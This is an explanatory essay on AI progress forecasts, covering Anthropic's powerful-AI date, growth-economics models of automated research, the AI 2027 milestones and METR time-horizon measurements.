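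He also doubted that AI would speed up its own development enough to make up the difference. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could break the trend, but he thought AI gets one that large about once a decade. The counterargument he took most seriously was that AI agents had gone from nearly useless to fairly good at software in about 18 months, so the trend might be too short to trust.

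### The timeline and what happened

Anthropic had published few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He took most of the steps from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and compressed them into about 60% of the time.

| Date | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Usually finish tasks that take an engineer a day; make research engineers 1.8 times as fast |
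| June 2026 | Usually finish two-week tasks; make engineers almost 3 times as fast |
| September 2026 | Usually finish tasks of many months; make engineers about 5 times as fast |
| December 2026 | Do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Do virtually all AI R&D |
| March 2027 | Meet the definition of powerful AI |

Two weeks contain ten working days, so going from one-day tasks to two-week tasks in three months is a tenfold increase. That requires task length to have a doubling time of a little under a month. Redwood Research later noted that it had doubled about every three and a half months during 2025.

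Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row, and he was close on ordinary engineering. By December, agents often finished day-long tasks, but people at OpenAI still often had to step in on shorter ones, so AI was not doing virtually all research engineering.

Progress was faster than Greenblatt had expected on two other points. In the timeline, AI completes massive software projects from scratch by October or November 2026, provided the results are easy to check. By April, Redwood Research reported that AI could often do easily checked work worth months or years of human effort. Greenblatt had expected AI to handle tasks about 4 times as long when they were easy to check and needed no new ideas, but the actual figure was around 20 times. METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, is hard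 to reconcile with his view that even a tenfold gain in engineering would speed it up by only 70%.

Greenblatt revised his views in February and March 2026, nearly doubling his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI R&D by the end of 2028, from around 15%. But he also judged that, at the current rate of improvement, AI would need at least several more years to match top experts' research taste. In his original essay, he had put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 15%, even if events kept up with the timeline through June. They did not, at least in ordinary engineering, so Anthropic's forecast will probably be wrong, although its July 2027 deadline is still seven months away.

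### How Anthropic's date moved

Amodei's dates for powerful AI have become later and less definite. In the January 2026 essay, he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, with a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few years. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) called it likely if scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come from more computing power, continued for "only a year or two longer". That points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, still one to two years away at the time of writing.

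He does not seem to regard this as a large miss. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. One of his nearer-term predictions came true late. He had expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025, but Greenblatt judged that this had not happened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

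By September, Amodei wanted AI progress to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted him as hoping that a slowdown would provide "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", so he presumably thought models had not reached those levels yet. If AI companies did slow down, Greenblatt's test would become harder to interpret, because AI might miss the July 2027 deadline for that reason, whether or not the original forecast was reasonable.

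### Famous theorems but no long projects

Suppose an AI can prove famous theorems but loses track of any project that lasts more than a few days, as was roughly true of some systems in December 2026. This AI can do the first thing on Amodei's list of examples of genius, but it is not powerful AI, because it can't work alone for weeks and because mathematics is only one field.

Running a million copies would not fix this if people had to divide each long project into pieces for them, because the supply of such people would again limit the research. But Amodei allows powerful AI to consist of several interacting models. If another model could manage the projects, and the combined system were as good in most other fields, it would qualify.

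The system would also fall short when judged by Greenblatt's three claims. It might do most of the work of a group of pure mathematicians, but his second claim requires that in most fields. It would not meet the first claim either, because AI R&D involves deciding which expensive experiments to run and when to abandon them.

Redwood Research suggests why an AI might have one ability without the other. When results are easy to check, an AI can notice its mistakes and try again, so poor judgment does little harm. This applies to formal proofs but not to choosing a research project. An AI can therefore become excellent at proving theorems well before it can run a laboratory, so proving a famous theorem is weaker evidence of a country of geniuses than Amodei's definition makes it seem.

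## Why automating the production of ideas may matter more than matching people task by task

Karnofsky and Amodei both put research first, even though it employs a small share of workers and an AI that could keep accounts, drive trucks and answer phones would replace far more people than one that could only do science. Karnofsky's reason was the shortage of human minds. In growth economics, that reason becomes an argument with four premises: any number of people can use an idea at once, long-run growth depends on how many people are looking for ideas, ideas get harder to find, and AI researchers could multiply as fast as computing power and better software allow. Most growth economists would accept something like the first three, while the fourth is a prediction about AI.

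### Ideas and the people who find them

The economist Paul Romer based his 1990 theory of growth on the observation that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A battery can power only one car at a time, but every battery factory could use the same electrolyte recipe. Similarly, an AI that invents a better method of bookkeeping could help every firm, while an AI bookkeeper does the books of just one.

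This is also why living standards can keep rising. A country that doubles its workers and factories can expect roughly double the output, so each person is no richer. If it also has better ideas, each person produces more, no matter how many people use those ideas.

In Romer's model, a fixed number of researchers could keep growth going forever. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen enormously without growth speeding up. In his version, now the benchmark for this kind of work, knowledge keeps growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too.

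New ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The pattern also holds for the US economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while productivity (output from a given amount of labour and equipment) grew by 1.41%. By the end of that period, research effort was nearly thirty times its 1948 level and productivity was about two and a half times as high.

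Those US figures come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), which reanalysed the same data. It could not statistically rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. One problem is that nobody knows which research to count. For example, Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't work out which research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs belonged in the total. The second premise therefore depends more on theory than on data, at least for whole economies.

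### The growth equation with human researchers

Jones's version fits in one line:

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of knowledge, for example 2% a year.
- A is the level of knowledge or technology already reached.
- S is the effective number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work.
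- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, as in Romer's model, they never do.

Suppose all the researchers are human and their number grows at rate n. For g to stay constant, the extra researchers must exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find. S^λ grows at λ·n and A^β grows at β·g, so λ·n = β·g, which gives g = (λ/β)·n.

The US figures imply that λ/β is about 0.27 (1.41 divided by 5.15). If the research workforce grew by only 1% a year, productivity would eventually grow by about 0.27% a year. If the workforce stopped growing, progress would continue but keep slowing. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is about 3.1 for the US economy when λ is 1, so with a constant workforce, each doubling of productivity would cut its growth rate to less than an eighth of its previous level.

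A sudden increase in the number of researchers speeds up growth only temporarily, because new ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. For growth to keep accelerating, each advance has to produce more researchers.

### When the number of researchers rises with knowledge

Scientific progress might multiply AI researchers in a way that it doesn't multiply human ones. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson roughly estimated that the chips used to train a very capable model could run it about 40 million times a second, with each run producing one small piece of output. Even if it took a thousand runs to match one second of a person's thinking, that would be equivalent to 40,000 people thinking at once, compared with the hundreds then working on the best systems at AI companies.

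To illustrate how they might multiply, he gave the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After three papers, it has found a way to run AI twice as efficiently, so there are now two AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, and the next doubling takes four papers. Two researchers write those in two months, so progress speeds up even though the doubling took more work. If it took eight papers instead, they would need four months, and progress would slow down. In general, progress slows down if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

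The equation gives the same result. Let the number of AI researchers be proportional to A, so that S = c·A, where c depends on how many chips there are. Then:

g = θ·(c·A)^λ·A^(−β) = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

Everything except A is now constant. If λ > β, or equivalently λ/β > 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as knowledge advances. If λ and β are equal, growth is steady, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

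Small differences in Erdil and colleagues' estimates determine whether progress would slow down or speed up. For the chess program Stockfish, λ is about 0.39 and β about 0.48. If the software that runs AI researchers improved in the same way, each doubling of efficiency would take about 6% longer than the one before. For programs that recognise images, the middle estimates are about 1.41 and 0.99, so each doubling would take about a quarter less time. If the first took nine months, roughly the historical pace for image recognition, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in about three years. Real progress would hit some physical limit first, but efficiency could rise a great deal before then.

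### Two feedback loops

That calculation holds the number of chips fixed, so all the gains come from better programs. This is the software loop, and a lasting acceleration from it alone is often called a software intelligence explosion. A second loop goes through the whole economy. Better technology raises output, people invest some of it in more machines, and those machines do more research and production.

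The condition for the second loop is easier to meet. Erdil and colleagues write output as Y = A·K^α, where K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Machines also do the research, so S is proportional to K. In steady growth, capital and output grow at the same rate, which equals the growth rate of A plus α times the growth rate of capital. By the earlier result, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of capital. Together these give λ/β + α = 1. If the sum is greater than 1, growth accelerates without limit.

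Labour accounts for about 0.6 of today's economy, so α is about 0.4. If machines did all the research but people still did their usual share of production, λ/β would have to be above 0.6. The US estimates of 0.25 to 0.32 are well below that. But if machines could also do all the production, α would rise to about 1, and almost any positive value of λ/β would be enough.

The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of growth models that automating all production would sharply raise growth by itself, whereas automating R&D would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. In the economy-wide loop, then, matching people at ordinary tasks may matter more than automating research. The case for automating research is strongest in the software loop, which needs no new factories and can run much faster.

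The loops can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years. Neither loop had to be strong enough to cause this alone, because progress in one field of research helped the others and higher output paid for more research.

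### Is λ greater than β?

For software, most estimates of λ/β are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below it.

| What researchers were improving | Estimate of λ/β | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | not given | Erdil and colleagues |
| A chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Programs that recognise images | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
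| Training by reward | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |

The third row comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also collects other researchers' estimates. Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for the research organisation Forethought, put the ratio between 1 and 4 and so consider a software explosion quite possible. Ho and Whitfill estimate 1.89 for language models. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI automation, uses 1.25 by default.

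Some of these numbers may be too high. The simplest way to estimate λ/β is to divide the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the effort, as Tadepalli does. This works if both have been growing steadily for a long time. They had not been for the chess program, and the shortcut gave 2.4 while Erdil and colleagues' more careful method gave 0.83. The two methods agreed much better for image recognition, so the error isn't always large.

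The other problem is that AI companies added computing power as well as researchers. If some of the progress came from running more and bigger experiments, an estimate that counts only people overstates how much the added researchers contributed. An AI company that multiplied its researchers without adding chips would then make less progress than the estimates suggest.

### Experiments need chips too

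*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, splits research effort into thinking and physical inputs. It replaces S with C^γ·P^(1−γ), where C is cognitive labour, P is physical labour and equipment, and γ (gamma) is about 0.7, based on the share of US research spending that goes to labour. If C rises with A but P stays fixed, the exponent on A becomes 0.7λ − β. Growth then accelerates only if λ/β is above about 1.43. The estimate for image recognition is barely above this threshold, and Tadepalli's is not above it. AI companies probably spend a larger share on equipment than the average American laboratory does, which would raise the threshold further.

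Even this version is fairly optimistic, because in it enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The formula above has σ = 1. When σ is below 1, a shortage of equipment eventually limits progress, however much thinking there is. At σ = 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

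Ege Erdil, who helped produce the estimates in the table, thinks this is the likely outcome. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett write that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but they think experiments matter too. In US manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, and they calculate that a similar value would end the software loop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They know of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

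In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, and got two incompatible results. In their main model, each can easily replace the other. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, σ fell to about 0, which means that neither can do much to replace the other. The data, which include rough estimates of computing power and wages, are too limited to show which result is right.

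Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to very fast software progress, but not a decisive one. Many improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and extra training on a small amount of data, need little computing power. Large gains in efficiency would also shorten training. If AI researchers had made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company could cut training from three months to one and still keep a gain of more than 3,000 times. But the company would first have to discover those gains, which may take large experiments.

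There may also be a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a lack of researchers has usually been a bigger problem than dividing up the research, because methods of dividing it have improved fast enough. If the number of AI researchers jumped, organising them could become the bigger problem. A value of λ estimated from decades of gradual hiring might then be too high.

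### Steps that people still have to do

All these calculations assume that AI can do every part of the researcher's job. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled AI as a new stage of automation, in which research and production both consist of many tasks and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. As machines get better at the automated tasks, those tasks become cheap and plentiful, and the tasks AI can't do may limit growth. Growth could still become explosive if AI automated every task, including the production of ideas.

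Even with this bottleneck, research could speed up enormously. The limit depends on σ, this time between tasks. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks at unlimited speed and people do the rest. If σ is 0, total research effort can rise at most tenfold. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it can rise at most about 370-fold.

Economists who expect slow change point to the size of the economy. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that people still have to choose which hypothesis to test even when computers do the calculations instantly, and that growth won't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of such steps. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to US history. If AI continues past patterns of automation, growth in the model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast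 as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

This history also gives some support to the other side. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If AI takes over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, the historical pace is a poor guide to future growth.

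Tadepalli applies the same idea to AI research and asks whether AI is taking over tasks fast enough. The usual growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one outstanding researcher, which is implausible. Tadepalli's model therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do more research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. It must also need less compute to run, because otherwise a fixed number of chips must be spread over more and more tasks.

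Each kind of progress has a ratio like λ/β, and both ratios must be above 1 for an explosion. The ratio is 3.45 for new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then varied the inputs at random within plausible ranges, and 49% of the simulations ended in an explosion. This isn't the probability of an explosion, since the ranges are partly a matter of judgment and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need. Efficiency was the main uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

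The figure for new tasks depends on measuring a task's difficulty by its length. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, and takes the distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's tests. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. But deciding which experiment to run may take a good researcher ten minutes and still be one of the last things AI learns to do well.

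### Research or ordinary work?

Erdil and Barnett also argue that R&D has accounted for only a small share of past growth, an objection that would apply even if AI could do all research. From 1988 to 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. Private R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points and public R&D about the same, so together they account for roughly a fifth of that growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

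They accept that AI used only to automate R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they think the same AI would be worth more in ordinary jobs. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect they attribute to a 1% increase in R&D.

Those percentages are for small increases, and AI could increase research far more than it could increase labour in general. If AI labour equal to the entire US workforce were spread across all jobs, it would double the supply of labour and raise output by about 52%. Erdil and Barnett note that the country spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so if the same AIs all did research, the research workforce would be about 21 times as large. If a 1% increase in R&D raises output by 0.12%, a fifth of the figure for labour, output would eventually rise by about 44%. If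 the figure is 0.3%, which Erdil and Barnett derive from Bloom and colleagues, output would rise by about 150%.

This comparison favors research because it leaves out laboratories and the years that discoveries take to spread. But it shows that growth accounting can't settle the dispute alone, because the answer depends on a number that economists don't know to within a factor of two or three. A small contribution from research to past growth also doesn't rule out the software loop, since past researchers' work didn't itself produce more researchers.

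Like the reader who commented on Karnofsky's series, Erdil and Barnett point out that people have already automated much research without any explosion. This is decent evidence that partial automation doesn't have a large effect, but weaker evidence about full automation.

### What each side would expect to see first

If the software loop is strong, the first signs should appear inside AI companies. Training and running models would take much less computing time on much the same chips, and each round of improvement would come sooner than the last. At ten times the usual pace, which is Davidson's example, training would become about 10,000 times as efficient in one year. Meanwhile, most other industries could look almost unchanged.

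Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation in ordinary work before any explosive progress in science or medicine. During those waves, AI companies would earn most of their money from routine office tasks, AI would displace many workers, and public opinion would shift. They expect AI to be able to do most ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's job. They also expect progress in AI to come mainly from building more computing power.

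METR's estimate that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed is consistent with both a strong software loop and a tight bottleneck. Even the extreme form of the bottleneck argument that Davidson described in 2023 allowed for a doubling or tripling. If AI labour kept multiplying much faster than the supply of chips, a strong software loop would keep progress accelerating, whereas a tight bottleneck would hold it at two or three times its old pace until companies added more computing power.

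## The steps from automated coding to automated AI research

The software loop can become strong only if AI takes over most of AI R&D. *AI 2027* forecasts that this will happen in stages, with coding automated first and the choice of experiments later. The scenario and OpenAI both give milestones along the way similar names, but define them so differently that two forecasts with the same date can refer to quite different events.

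### The milestones in AI 2027

In the scenario, very fast progress begins with a superhuman coder. Under the definition in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, and each agent must on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 100 researchers would need 3,000 agents, and a task that takes its best coder a month would take an agent a day. The tasks include setting up experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run.

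A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for everything the best human AI researcher does. A superintelligent AI researcher is also much more skilled. On a logarithmic scale, its lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. For example, if the best researcher's work were worth four times the median researcher's, the AI's would be worth 16 times the best researcher's. The last milestone, artificial superintelligence, requires a similar lead over the best people at every mental task.

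Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no new researchers or chips. They then estimated how much AI at each milestone would speed up software progress.

| Milestone | Time to the next one with people alone (80% range) | Speed of software progress with AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of none; otherwise 4 years (1.5–10) | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
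| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3–380) | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

Four years of human progress would take almost ten months at 5 times the normal speed and about two months at 25 times. In the simulation, the speed rises gradually from 5 to 25 times, and the median gap between the first two milestones is a little under four months. Four professional forecasters gave a combined median of more than six months for the same gap. The estimates for the later gaps are mostly guesswork, as their ranges show. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

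### Research taste

A superhuman coder may lack research taste, or judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that such a coder would speed up coding by a factor of about 100, but software progress by a factor of only 5. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, work out what the results meant and decide what to try next. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's main scenario, elite human scientists make these decisions and large teams of agents carry out their plans.

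Taste matters more as coding gets faster, because a company with a fixed number of chips can run only so many experiments. Once agents write code almost instantly, faster coding just makes the queue for chips longer. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, and a researcher whose experiments are twice as useful can make the same progress with half the chips.

Nobody knows how hard it will be to train AI to have good taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already have it, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI. They gave a 25% chance that developers would need new training tasks, which might take people two years to build but would need no more computing power to run than the old ones. In the remaining 60% of cases, people would need about five years, because the training would require either much more computing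 power or a scientific breakthrough.

Suggested training tasks include predicting the result of an experiment before it runs, managing a team of coding agents that tries to replicate a paper, and predicting the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months without any information from that period. The last task seems workable because the answers already exist, although they cover only the directions people chose to explore.

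An AI with better taste could also help build a successor with even better taste. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, examines whether this alone could make progress accelerate after AI has taken over AI R&D. That depends on whether taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find, much like the comparison of λ and β in the growth equation. Under median assumptions, taste improves too slowly, and each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. More chips and better coding would also help, so progress could accelerate even if better taste were not enough by itself.

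### Easier versions of the same milestones

The December 2025 model replaced the superhuman coder with the automated coder, which can take over from a company's entire coding staff. Under the exact definition, AI using 5% of the company's computing power would be as productive on its own as the human coders would be without AI. This is close to Cotra's parity, applied only to coding. The automated coder is the easier milestone because the agents don't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as people.

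The superhuman AI researcher milestone also became easier to reach, though its name stayed the same. With 1% of the company's computing power, the system must show as much research taste as the human researchers would if each were as skilled as the best of them. It must also be an automated coder. The exact definition compares AI alone with people alone, so a company with such a system might still do better using both. This makes the definition weaker than the AI Futures Project's claim that the system would make all human researchers obsolete.

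The superintelligent AI researcher is also defined by its lead over people, but this lead is measured in standard deviations, which show how far someone is from the average. If the best researcher were three standard deviations above the median researcher, the AI would need to be nine above the median. The model also includes a later milestone outside research, an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, such an AI could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely.

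OpenAI's milestones allow people a larger role. Its "research intern" works under human direction, and the definition specifies no success rate and no limit on how much direction people can provide. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that it had reached this milestone is therefore hard to dispute but not very informative.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can "work under human supervision" to advance AI and AI safety research. OpenAI could meet this goal while its staff still chose what to study. The system would then do much less than the term "researcher" usually implies, since choosing what to study is what separates a researcher from an intern.

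### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on the research tasks that its staff delegate to agents, grouped by how long each would take a person. The agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. An intern who needed help with more than half of these tasks would still take up a lot of a supervisor's time.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a model after training. These results don't fit neatly into an order in which AI masters all coding before it moves on to research. An automated coder would have to do the inference tasks well, so judged by these tasks alone, OpenAI's agents haven't completed the first stage, automated coding.

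### How long a task can AI complete?

Most forecasts of the automated coder have started from METR's time horizons. METR gives AI models a set of tasks, measures or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the longest time horizon for public models was up to 27 hours, on new, harder tasks with easily checked answers. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

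The new tasks were necessary because the old ones had become almost too easy for the models. Earlier in the year, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the old set had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. In January she had predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is quite close to her original prediction, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

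The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon. The main concern in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) was that METR treats the human times as exact, although some are guesses or come from only a few attempts. Allowing for this in several ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time as well.

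The same proportional increase in task length is harder for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Extending time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons was probably easier to achieve than it looked on METR's chart.

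### From benchmark tasks to a company's work

Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't show when AI will be able to replace a company's coders, because no one knows how long a time horizon that requires. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives two guesses of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on tasks like METR's. Lifland's median was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

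They disagreed so much partly because benchmark tasks leave out a lot of what makes programming at a company hard. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. At a company, the request may be vague, the program may have half a million lines of code, and several projects may depend on each other. Lifland guessed that, at the 2024 pace of progress, AI would need about three more months to learn to handle such large programs. He guessed it would then need another six months to learn to work from a vague description without ready-made tests, though this second step could take anywhere from about three weeks to almost four years.

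METR has started to test for this kind of judgment. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is fairly direct evidence about research taste, since designing evaluations is a normal part of AI R&D. Training by reward may have helped less here than with coding, because no program can score the results. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

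Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* describes tests of both engineering and research judgment. One measures how much faster AI can make a piece of training code run, an engineering task with a clear score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a similar problem to compare people working with different models. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. In another Anthropic test, models choose the next step in a research project, and their score rose from 51% to 64%. This test comes closer to measuring research taste, although choosing a good next step is easier when someone else has already chosen the project.

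Anthropic's most impressive result came from a project on weak supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one that makes more mistakes. The usual measure is how much of the performance gap the training recovers. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 80% after learning from correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%.

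The agents clearly did better than the two people they were compared with, but two is a small comparison group, and the problem suits AI because a computer can calculate the score. The result is good evidence that AI can solve a research problem once someone has turned it into a number to maximise, but weaker evidence that AI could have recognised which problem was worth solving.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work?

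The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks no longer reflect what happens inside AI companies. He compares time horizons, meaning the length of tasks at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

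Redwood Research had earlier estimated a much smaller gap. It thought AI's time horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, and that the difference wasn't growing quickly.

A rough comparison of the November figures gives a number in between. OpenAI's agents finished a little under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so their time horizon at 50% success is probably around that length. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 7 to 14 times as long.

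Part of the disagreement may come from the success rate. AI that often fails at random, even on short tasks, can have a fairly long time horizon at 50% success and a very short one at 80%. Naam's benchmark figures are also partly indirect, since he converts each model's score on a general index of AI ability into a METR time horizon. And a task can count as needing help for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, a researcher might interrupt an agent because plans changed, or because giving a hint is quicker than waiting.

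Still, Naam's main point seems right. Company work is messier than benchmark tasks, and an AI that completes a 27-hour benchmark task can't be trusted with most three-day jobs. This undermines any forecast that assumes an automated coder will arrive once METR's time horizon reaches a certain length. The AI Futures Project had reached a similar view by August. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

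### How the forecast dates have moved

In 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much later, and in 2026 it moved them much earlier. The dates below are medians unless stated otherwise, and they do not all refer to the same milestone.

| When made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo and Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland mid-2032 |
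| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: probably in 2027 |

The scenario put the arrival of a superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than any of these forecasters' median dates, although 2027 was one of the most likely years in their models.

Most of the delay in the December 2025 forecast came from improvements to the model, not from disappointing AI progress. With Lifland's median assumptions, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up AI R&D before it could do all the coding. In the old model, if AI doubled research productivity, software efficiency grew twice as fast indefinitely. This amounted to setting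 β to zero in the growth equation, so that ideas never got harder to find. The old model also had a programming error that exaggerated the effect of early AI help.

Actual progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By April, the forecasts were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one.

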